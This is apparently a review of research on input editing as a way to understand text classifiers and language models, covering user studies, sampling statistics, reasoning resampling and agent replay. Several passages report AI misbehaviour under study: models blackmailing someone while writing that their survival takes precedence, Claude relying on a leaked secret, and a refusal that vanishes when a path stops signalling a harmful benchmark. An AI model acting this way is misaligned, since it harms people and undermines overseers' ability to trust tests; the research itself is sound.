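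The guessing scores are averages over all 30 reviews, including the first few, when nobody had learned anything yet. Comparing early guesses with late ones would show whether people improved.

Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of a model's associations without learning how the model combines them. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a linear model adds up contributions from 100 words, drawn at random from the same normal distribution around zero. A participant knows exactly what five of the words contribute and guesses the label from those five alone. The guess will be right with probability

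$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{5}{100}} \approx 0.57.$$

A participant who knows five words can therefore predict a whole review's label hardly better than by guessing. But they can lower the model's confidence by deleting the words that support the label and leaving the other 95 alone. Their edits can show that they have learned something about the model even when their predictions don't.

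The experiment can't show whether editing itself helps people understand a model, because every group could edit, including those without explanations. The differences between groups measure what an explanation adds to editing. Changes within a group between training and test aren't reliable evidence of learning either, because the two stages used different reviews. People who edited the linear model without explanations flipped 8.2% of labels in training and 15.0% at test, but the test reviews may have been easier to flip. With BERT, the corresponding rate fell from 15.0% to 12.4%.

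### People who can change the input and people who can't

To measure the benefit of experimenting, a study needs a comparison group that isn't allowed to experiment. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) included one, although its model handled applications for a university course rather than text. The linear model used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to sort applicants into four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

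The 199 online participants used one of four interfaces or saw only a list of the attributes. Two interfaces let people change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed. The other two showed 20 fixed applicants. One interface of each kind also showed how the attributes added up to the decision. Everyone then answered 12 questions about the model, for example whether a higher verbal or a higher quantitative test score would help an applicant more. Some questions hid an attribute's name so that participants couldn't answer from common sense.

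People who saw only the list got an average of 4.6 questions right. The other averages were:

| | Fixed applicants | Adjustable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Decision and how it adds up | 6.0 | 7.5 |

People who could change the attributes therefore answered about one and a half to two more questions correctly out of 12. Cheng and colleagues report a benefit of 2.06 questions, but their figures imply that this comparison counts the people who saw only the list as users of a fixed interface. Based on the group averages, the benefit was 1.8 questions without the display of how the decision adds up and 1.5 with it. People who could change the attributes also took about four minutes longer.

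This is good evidence that experimenting helped, but it may not have helped people understand the model. The interface seems to have stayed open during the quiz, so participants may have been able to enter the applicant from a question and read off the answer. They would then have learned how to use the tool, which is valuable, but they might have done no better than anyone else once it was closed.

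A linear model is also the easiest kind to learn about by changing one thing at a time. Raising a test score by ten points adds the same amount to every applicant's total, so a user who tries it on one applicant learns its effect on all of them. In the gangster-movie sentences, by contrast, the effect of "not" seemed to depend on the next word.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) objects that Cheng and colleagues didn't measure what people would have guessed before using the interface. That matters less than the paper suggests, because random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start. Mindlin and colleagues included this measurement in their own study by first asking participants to guess the incomes of ten people from census-style data. Participants then learned about a model that predicts income, and finally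 predicted its output for the same ten people.

During the learning phase, 54 participants read a full report on each prediction. Another 53 got the same information in a chat window by clicking on questions, such as what would happen if one attribute changed. The chat group predicted the model's output better at the end ($p = 0.004$). During the learning phase, participants also had to predict the output for a slightly modified version of a person they had just studied. The chat group did no better at this task, which was the closest to predicting the effect of an edit.

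Both groups had access to the same what-if answers, so this study measures the benefit of choosing questions rather than of experimenting. Within the chat group, people who asked more questions about single attributes also understood the model better, with a correlation of 0.51. The questions may have helped, or more diligent people may both ask more questions and do better on tests. Oddly, the participants who understood the model best and those who understood it least both rated the what-if question the least useful. The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with an attribute the researchers had made up, and some of these people may simply have failed to understand the model.

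Understanding may depend as much on what people see after a change as on whether they chose the change. In an experiment with tabular data reported in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people who saw ranges of values understood the model significantly better than a control group, but people who saw single counterfactuals did not. A range shows where the prediction changes, while a single counterfactual shows only one point beyond that boundary. The What-If Tool's plot of capital gains also showed where the prediction changed, which explained the two contradictory comparisons. Text has no such ranges, so a user has to try several wordings.

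No one seems to have published an equivalent of Cheng and colleagues' comparison for a text classifier. A good version would have one group edit reviews freely, a second group watch a recording of those edits with the model's predictions, and a third see the same number of unrelated reviews. All three would then take the same test with the tool closed. Comparing the first two groups would show whether it matters that people choose the edits themselves.

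### Feeling that you understand

Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) describe RECAST, an editor that shows a BERT classifier's estimate of how likely a comment is to be toxic and updates this score as the user types. It also underlines the words with the highest attention weights in BERT and suggests replacements that lower the score. Fifty people edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four with RECAST. Afterwards, 80% agreed that RECAST had helped them understand how the classifier labels comments, but participants weren't asked to predict any labels.

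The edits don't show how much people learned about the classifier. It still labelled 2.4% of the comments edited with RECAST toxic, compared with 9.9% of those edited without it. But participants using RECAST could see the score and choose from replacements the program had already checked, so they could succeed without understanding the classifier. Human raters found the comments edited with RECAST toxic more often than those edited without it, so making text acceptable to the classifier didn't necessarily make it less offensive.

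In other studies, too, people's sense of how much they have learned is a poor guide to what they know. Hase and Bansal's students rated explanations of text predictions on a seven-point scale, and a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Members of Mindlin and colleagues' chat group were better at predicting the model but didn't feel that they understood it more. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) reports a study in which people could edit an image and watch the prediction and its explanation change. Some cleared up a misunderstanding that way, but participants found the edits overwhelming and didn't rate their understanding of the model significantly higher.

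In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) found signs that experimenting with a model can make people's beliefs about it less accurate. Their participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or guessed someone's profession from a short biography, with help from a model. Some could edit the input and see how the model's prediction changed. This didn't improve their decisions on any task, although they found the model's help more useful in the reoffending tasks. When asked which features were important for predicting reoffending, they were more likely than people with fixed explanations to name age and race, and less likely to name the features that mattered most in the model's computation. Liu and colleagues suspect that interactive explanations reinforce existing biases. A person who already believes that race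 matters will probably try changing it first, and may then remember the cases where the prediction changed.

Highlights can narrow people's experiments in a similar way. In the hotel-review study, people who saw LIME's highlights made 67% of their first word replacements among the top fifth of highlighted words, but they were no better at flipping labels than people without highlights.

### Studies with large language models

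Recent user studies with large language models measure related things, but none found for this report compares people who can try their own inputs with people who can't. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closest to the tests described here. Participants saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. In one example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it. Hong and Roth report that the explanations made people's predictions more accurate. They also had two language models make the same kind of prediction, and the models' gains depended heavily on how the question had been changed and on which model was predicting. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy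 by about 30 points on average and the stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) asked people who had written instructions for a chatbot to predict its character traits, and compared their predictions with measurements taken inside the model rather than from its replies. The predictions were better than chance, but people greatly overestimated desirable traits such as empathy and underestimated how sycophantic the chatbot would be. Trying out their instructions on a few messages would probably have helped them, but the comparison doesn't test that. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people either one response to a prompt or ten. They asked about trust and workload, but didn't ask people to predict what the model would do next.

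### What an edit can teach

The best case for experimenting comes from a RECAST user who tested two sentences. An affectionate sentence containing a swear word scored 100% for toxicity, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2%. The user concluded that the system was flawed, which is justified because one clear mistake is enough to refute the claim that a classifier reliably recognises hostility. The more general explanation, that the classifier responds to rude words and ignores meaning, is a good hypothesis, but testing it would take many more sentences. A researcher could use a rule to add and remove swear words in hundreds of comments.

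Experimenting helps people form such hypotheses and rule out bad ones. The evidence that it lets them predict a text model's output is much weaker. Participants in the hotel-review study made over 200 edits each and still guessed labels about as well as someone unfamiliar with the model might. The experts in the Polyjuice study were wrong on almost half of the edits chosen to surprise them.

Users can easily check their understanding by writing down a prediction before running each edit. Someone else, or a program, should choose the edits, since people tend to pick ones whose effect they already expect. If half of 20 edits flip the label, someone guessing will get about 10 right and has roughly a 2% chance of getting 15 or more.

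## What changes when the model writes text instead of choosing a label?

A classifier normally returns the same probabilities each time it is given the same review, and a label flip is easy to recognise. A large language model's written answer, however, can run to several pages, so someone has to decide which differences between two answers count. The model also usually generates text by sampling. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, as in the repeat runs on invented patients, so an answer that changes after an edit may not have changed because of the edit.

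In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) deal with both problems by choosing one property of the answer and counting how often it occurs. One prompt asked Google's language model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite its parameter names, the function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers.

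Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` doesn't change what the function does, but it reduced the errors to 1 in 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. For this script, that is strong evidence that the names caused the errors.

### Deciding what counts as a change

The nearest equivalent of a classifier's probability is the probability of one fixed answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, it is

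$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

According to PAIR, LIT can display such scores for answers the user specifies in advance. The score involves no sampling, so even a small change is visible. But each score covers only one wording. If an edit lowers the probability of "Yes, it does", that probability may have moved to "no", or just to another wording such as "Yes, that's right". The measure works best when the prompt restricts the answer to a single word or letter.

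Measuring the share of sampled answers with some property, as in the Gemma example, works however the answers are worded. A program can check simple properties, such as whether the final number is 19. For more complicated ones, researchers often use a second language model as a judge. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes how CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues' automated procedure, does this. One model writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and another answers it for every response from before and after the edit. The fixed question matters because a judge asked only whether two long answers differ would nearly always say yes.

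Judges make mistakes, which usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose the judge wrongly answers "yes" for a share $f$ of the responses without the property and wrongly answers "no" for a share $m$ of those with it. If an edit changes the true share from $p$ to $p'$, the measured change will on average be

$$(1 - f - m)(p' - p).$$

If the judge's two error rates are both 10%, a true fall from 80% to 30% would appear as a fall from 74% to 34%. But the formula assumes that the edit doesn't affect the error rates. If an edit makes the answers longer and the judge mislabels long answers more often, those errors alone could produce an apparent effect. Someone should therefore check a few of the judge's decisions for both the original and edited inputs.

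A similarity score, usually computed from embeddings of the two answers, doesn't require anyone to choose a property first. It helps people notice that something changed, but it doesn't show what. Two answers could be almost identical except that one gives the range as 2 to 11 and the other as 2 to 9, while two correct explanations could share very little wording. Answers to the same prompt also vary, so the similarity between answers before and after an edit means little unless it is compared with the similarity among answers to the original prompt.

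### Telling an effect from chance

Suppose a model answers "yes" in 12 of 20 samples before an edit and in 15 of 20 after it. The share has risen from 60% to 75%, which sounds substantial. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{20} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20}} \approx 0.146,$$

so the rise of 0.15 is only about one standard error, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large. With the same shares in 400 samples each, the standard error falls to 0.033 and the rise is about 4.6 standard errors. Chance would almost never produce that.

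Few people will run 800 samples to test every idea about a prompt, so CHIVE looks only for large effects. It takes 30 answers to each version of the prompt and counts an edit as having an effect if the behaviour's frequency changes by at least 50 percentage points. It counts a change of at most 15 points as no effect and leaves out the edits in between. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit does nothing to it, the difference will still reach 50 points by chance about once in 7,000 tries. With 10 answers to each version, the number Karvonen and colleagues used when they needed cheaper data for training models, the chance is about 4%.

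As with slices, trying many edits makes such accidents likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured the problem for individual steps in the reasoning that small Qwen3 models write before answering. Of the steps that an ordinary significance test identified as influential in half of the samples, only 10% to 37% passed the same test on the other half. The estimated effects shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size. The paper's own selection procedure held up at least 97% of the time by its own criterion, so identifying influential steps reliably may still be possible.

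Some edits have real effects that explain very little. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial rewording. More samples would only confirm the change. The researchers use language-model judges to filter out such cases, along with edits that change several things at once. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 edits, costs them roughly one to two dollars.

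### Tracing an answer back to part of the prompt

A long prompt can be edited in far more ways than anyone can test, and salience scores can help users choose which edits to try. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) extends LIT's salience maps to generated text. The user clicks on part of the model's answer, such as a sentence, and Sequence Salience shades the preceding text according to how much each part is estimated to have influenced the selection. The shaded text includes earlier parts of the answer, because the model generates each token from all the preceding ones.

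To compute the scores, the tool keeps the answer fixed and calculates gradients for the selected tokens. It can then add up the token scores within each word, sentence, line or paragraph. With the gradient norm, the score of a segment $G$ is

$$S(G) = \sum_{i \in G} \lVert \nabla_{e_i} \ell \rVert,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $\ell$ is the model's score for the selected part of the answer. Adding up makes a long prompt readable, but it favours long segments. A sentence of 40 tokens that score 0.01 each gets 0.4, more than a single decisive word that scores 0.2. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't find it a serious problem in their own examples.

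In one of these, a developer wants Google's Gemma model to recommend dishes from a menu. The prompt contains three worked examples, and the developer tests it on a user who likes cheese, can't eat eggs and is considering quiche Lorraine. Gemma's analysis correctly mentions the eggs, but its recommendation is "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

The developer selects the recommendation, and the map highlights a line from the second worked example, which is about onion soup for someone who dislikes onions. The highlighted line, that the soup contains onions, is correct, but the next line is "You have to try it." The developer takes this for a copying mistake, corrects the example's recommendation and runs the prompt again.

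The map pointed to the right example but highlighted the line above the mistake, so the developer still had to read the example to find the mistake. Tenney and colleagues don't report Gemma's output after the correction alone, so the case doesn't establish that the mistake caused the bad advice. The developer then added two instructions to the prompt, one of which asked for a clear statement about dietary restrictions, and Gemma generated "Not suitable for you". Since the prompt now contained both changes, running it several times with only the correction and several times with only the instructions would show which one mattered.

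In another case, the developer removes the calculation notes from a maths problem, and the salience scores concentrate more on the relevant numbers. The model still gets the sum wrong, so the answer still needs checking even when the salience map looks more sensible.

### Adding a worked example to the prompt

The onion-soup example illustrates few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved cases before the real question. Adding a solved case changes the input but not the model's parameters. The user can also change a solved case's content, position or label.

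The order of the examples in the prompt can matter a great deal. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which reordering the same examples caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often didn't suit another. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so a single order is a tiny sample. Research from 2024 found that models that can read very long prompts were much less sensitive to order once the prompt contained hundreds of examples.

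The content matters too, but the same review cites evidence that examples help even when they are irrelevant to the question, perhaps because they show the model what form an answer should take. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on explanations by adding a short justification to each solved case and trying the prompts on four models and six sets of questions. The justifications often raised accuracy on classification tasks, but the results on maths problems varied with the model and with who or what had written them.

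They then swapped the justifications, giving each case one from another case or from a different dataset. Performance was only partly robust to the swaps, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from content that fits the case. The swaps are a good control because they don't change the prompt's layout. But all the solved cases were questions that the model had previously got wrong, so the benefit may differ for examples chosen at random.

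Much less of this evidence isolates the effect of the label. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists the definition of the labels, the choice of examples and their order among the things that affect a model's output. Dhaini and colleagues found that a model's justifications of the correct answers were more helpful on average than its justifications of its own wrong answers. But that comparison changes the whole justification. A cleaner test would keep a solved case word for word and change only its label, as the developer did with the recommendation for onion soup.

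### Changes that shouldn't matter

If replacing a colon with a dash changes a model's answers, some of the effect of any other edit may also come from how it changes the prompt's appearance. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only details such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and the accuracy of some models changed by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). Another 2024 study in the same review compared plain text with three structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best everywhere, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to the format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it.

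Rewording can have similarly large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the scores and which models scored highest. In other research it covers, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompt, more than 45 points below its score with the best.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that prompt sensitivity fell as models within a family got larger, and that almost all models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than the versions without that training. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary ones. Sensitivity also dropped sharply when the prompt contained one solved example instead of none. These comparisons cover open model families such as Llama,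 Qwen and Olmo, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest commercial models.

Some apparent changes in accuracy are changes in whether the scoring program can read the answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, asking for answers in five output formats, and collected 140,000 responses. Sensitivity to format differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy was associated with how often the program could extract an answer. For example, a model that writes the correct number outside the required brackets scores zero, even though the user might not care about the brackets.

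Taking more samples of one prompt doesn't remove the influence of its wording. Suppose an edit's true effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a researcher tries the edit in $k$ wordings and takes $n$ samples before and after it in each, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{kn}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers with the property. With $\sigma = 0.10$ and $p = 0.5$, taking 400 samples on each side from a single wording gives a standard error of 0.106. Spreading the same 400 samples over 20 wordings gives 0.042. The number of model runs is identical, so anyone who wants to make a claim that goes beyond one exact prompt should vary the wording first.

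### Replacing one step of the reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is output, but it also becomes input for the text that follows, so a researcher can edit it like a prompt. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses this to find which sentences in the reasoning affect the final answer.

To test sentence $S_i$, they keep everything before it and have the model write that sentence and all the following ones again, 100 times. They discard the continuations in which the new sentence, $T_i$, means much the same as the old one. Then they compare the final answers with those from continuations that keep the original sentence:

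$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A'$ is the answer without the original sentence and $A$ is the answer with it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$, is zero when $A'$ and $A$ have the same distribution. Suppose 90% of the continuations with the original sentence end in "19" and 10% in "20", but without it the shares are 40% and 60%. The importance is then 0.75. This number doesn't show whether the sentence helped or did harm, so the researcher also has to check the accuracy.

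Bogdan and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, starts from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the continuations become less and less accurate. In sentence 13 the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first, and accuracy rises steeply.

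Earlier studies often interrupted the reasoning and forced the model to answer immediately. That method misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has only said it will do the calculation and can't yet use the result. It also makes calculations look like the most important steps. Resampling gives more weight to plans and moments of doubt or backtracking, because once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually do the calculation anyway. These averages come from 20 chains of reasoning on 10 maths problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time.

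The method requires a lot of computation, which *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticises. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per chain. Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking the model's attention to one sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later tokens changed. This doesn't require new continuations, but its results agreed only loosely with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20).

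A deleted idea can also return a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. In their test scenario, models can blackmail someone, and they sometimes write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before they do. Removing these sentences took about one to four replacements and made almost no difference to how often the models blackmailed someone. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence.

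The second finding is less convincing than the first. To measure it, Macar and colleagues selected continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appeared again. If that sentence was a plan to threaten someone with exposure, this selection would favour continuations without blackmail even if the sentence had no effect. The same selection could easily have exaggerated the influence of the sentences about survival, but their measured effect was still close to zero, which suggests that they had little influence.

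The scenario also gives a reason to be careful with edits typed by hand. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other chains of reasoning, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. When the model itself generated a sentence with the intended meaning at that point (resampling), the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. The immediate effects were more similar. The plan changed after 64.7% of handwritten insertions and 67.4% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues observe that models often ignore or soon override sentences they didn't generate, which would explain why the difference appears mainly in the final decision.

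### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands and reading their output. One run can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and an early change can affect everything after it. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets users search records of these runs and restart a run from an edited step. It saves copies of the agent's virtual machine during the run, so the files and programs are in the same state when the agent resumes (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Docent*).

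They used it on a security exercise in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to break into a blogging service to find a secret string. Claude had found the string in a configuration file that was exposed by accident. When they removed the string from the output Claude received and resumed the run, Claude failed 10 times out of 10. This is good evidence that the earlier success depended on the leak, but weaker evidence that Claude couldn't solve the exercise properly, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail 10 times in a row about 6% of the time.

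In another example, Claude refused a request to plagiarise a short story after receiving an error message that contained the file path "benchmark/harmful_tools/". When Meng and colleagues shortened the path to "tools/", Claude no longer refused. Claude may have inferred from the folder name that this was a test, or the word "harmful" may have been enough. Replacing only "benchmark" or only "harmful" would separate these explanations. Repeated runs would be necessary here too, since the write-up doesn't give a number for either version.

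A change to an agent's environment often combines several edits. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* reports that "simply adding" missing software packages raised GPT-4o's success rate on a set of security tasks from 68.6% to 78%. According to the longer write-up by Meng and colleagues, the team also turned on network access, which at least one task required, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the packages.

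Docent's current documentation focuses more on analysing runs than on editing them. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* calls it a "behavior analysis platform for agents" and recommends it for improving an agent's instructions and tools, comparing versions of a model and finding faulty tests. Users can also build judges that measure how common a behaviour is, and a coding agent can write the analysis as a script that others can read and rerun. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's open-source tool for analysing transcripts.

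Such searches can quickly find a step worth editing, but their results need checking. Meng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives". In the case of the leaked string, the check was to rerun the agent without it.

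## Can a language model say which edit would change its answer?

A user can also ask a language model to write an edit that would change its answer, instead of searching for one. The user can then run the model on the edited text to check whether the answer changes.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) illustrate this check with a résumé. They asked Llama2 70B, a language model from Meta, whether the candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, and it answered no. They then asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer yes, and the model changed "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". In a new chat session, they gave it the edited résumé with the original question, and it answered yes.

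The model had therefore predicted its own answer correctly. If it had answered no again despite the new degree, its prediction would have been wrong.

The old conversation contains a request for a résumé that would get a yes, and the model might answer yes because of that request, whatever the résumé contains. In a new session, the model sees only the question and the edited résumé.

A successful flip says little if the model has rewritten the whole text, so researchers also measure how much of it changed.

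A failed check shows only that one explanation was wrong. The model might have produced a better edit in response to a different request. Madsen and colleagues tried several wordings of the request on Llama2 70B, but the wording made little difference.

The researchers tested five models on four tasks. They asked each model for edits that would change its answer, lists of important words, and texts with the important words blacked out. If the model had identified the right words, it should have answered "unknown" once they were gone. No model passed reliably on every task and type of explanation. Edits by Llama2 and Mistral worked consistently only on film reviews, and edits by Falcon never worked well. On film reviews, Llama2 did best with edits, Mistral with word lists, and Falcon 40B with blacked-out texts. These models are now old, but the check is still in use.

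### Flip rates for ten models

The most detailed recent results come from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on sentiment in film reviews and a yes/no version of natural language inference. They switched off random sampling, so chance differences between runs can't explain changes in a model's answer.

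In the sample prompt, the model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" negative. It then rewrites the sentence as "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and labels this version positive when given it separately. The edit changes the label, but it replaces all three criticisms at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

The table gives the results for six of the models with the basic prompt. Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance between the two texts to the length of the longer one. Overlap is the share of the model's changes that fall inside passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct label.

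| Model | Flip rate, reviews | Closeness, reviews | Overlap, reviews | Flip rate, inference | Closeness, inference | Overlap, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 22.4% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 0.70 | 0.36 | 64.8% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 0.88 | 0.44 | 87.2% | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 0.61 | 0.29 | 52.8% | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 0.73 | 0.33 | 80.0% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
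| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 93.7% | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Larger models do better. Across all the settings, doubling a model's size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. The rise can't continue for long, and there are signs that it has already stopped. Between the 32-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, the rate rose from 92.0% to 94.0% on reviews but fell from 94.7% to 93.7% on inference.

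The 3% for Llama 1B, the smallest model, may have little to do with self-knowledge. The model edited about half of each review on average, yet its label almost never changed. It may have been giving nearly every review the same label, in which case no edit could have passed.

Kalyvas and colleagues also interpret the overlap scores as a sign that larger models find the evidence behind their own decisions. The scores are hard to judge without knowing how much of the text the annotators marked. An overlap of 0.5 is impressive if they marked a tenth of each review, but if they marked half, random edits would score the same. The marked passages also come from ERASER, so they record people's reasons, which may differ from the model's.

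The inference results are also uncertain because the two sentences in the sample prompt seem to be in the wrong order. The model answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". It doesn't, although the reverse is roughly true. The flip rate compares the model's answers only with each other, so a wrong first answer doesn't invalidate it. But if the experiment used the same order, it's unclear what task the models were doing.

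Two variations of the prompt produced different kinds of edits. Requesting the edit in the same conversation as the original answer gave the highest flip rate of the three versions in 12 of 20 comparisons. Having the model first list the words that had caused its label, then change only those, usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the human evidence.

Listing the words first gave a higher flip rate than the basic prompt in 11 of the 20 comparisons, and a slightly higher average, at 63% compared with 62%. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it lowered the flip rate, but their figures don't support this as a general claim. The rate did fall on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. For those models, at least, edits that looked more sensible to a person were worse predictions of the model's own behaviour.

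### Finding the smallest edit

A flip rate of 94% suggests that large models can predict their own answers well, but the test allows much bigger changes than necessary. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135, and would switch to low risk at 128. If it gives 110 as a value that would have changed its prediction, it's right, but the change is larger than needed. If it gives 132, it's wrong, and a patient who relied on its answer would aim for the wrong target.

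Ordinary text can be edited in too many ways for anyone to check whether an edit was the smallest that would change the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by describing people and houses with only two to four attributes each. One task was to predict from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 possible people, so the researchers could ask the model about every one of them and find the nearest person who got the other answer.

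If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the model's edit and $x^{*}$ the nearest input with the other answer, the excess distance is

$$d(x, x') - d(x, x^{*}).$$

The distance $d$ is the average difference across the attributes, with each numerical difference divided by that attribute's range. It runs from 0 to 1, so an excess of 0.5 means that the edit was larger than necessary by half the maximum distance.

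The researchers tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. When asked only for an edit that would change the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that did. All of o3's edits changed its prediction, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. That edit would flip almost any model's prediction, so it reveals little about o3's.

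When the researchers asked models for the smallest edit that would change their prediction, the average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Most of the edits were too small to change the prediction, though those that did change it were close to the minimum. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of the edits were the smallest possible, and no model reached 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for explanations other than poor self-prediction. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so most of its failures didn't happen because its predictions shifted with the wording and left no stable answer to find. Some models were also bad at measuring distance, but that can't fully explain the failures, because o3 always picked the closest of four candidates and still couldn't reliably find an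 edit that worked and was minimal.

The researchers read 30 examples of written reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. None addressed what the model itself would predict for the edited house. The reasoning often referred to the decision boundary of some other model that it couldn't inspect. Explicitly telling DeepSeek R1 to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

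These results fit with the high flip rates on film reviews. Changing "dull" to "engaging" moves a text far across the boundary between negative and positive, and any reader could predict the effect. But finding the exact income boundary requires information about one particular model. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, though, and newer ones may do better.

### Inserting a word and checking the stated reason

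Most people who ask a model for an explanation want a reason rather than an edit. Researchers can test a reason by editing the input themselves, checking that the answer changes, and seeing whether the model's explanation mentions what they changed.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert words into a model's input and, when the prediction changes, check whether the new explanation mentions them. One example pairs a premise about a man in a black suit with the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit". The model labelled the pair neutral and explained that not all men are tall. When they inserted "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, the label changed to contradiction. The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour that had apparently caused the change.

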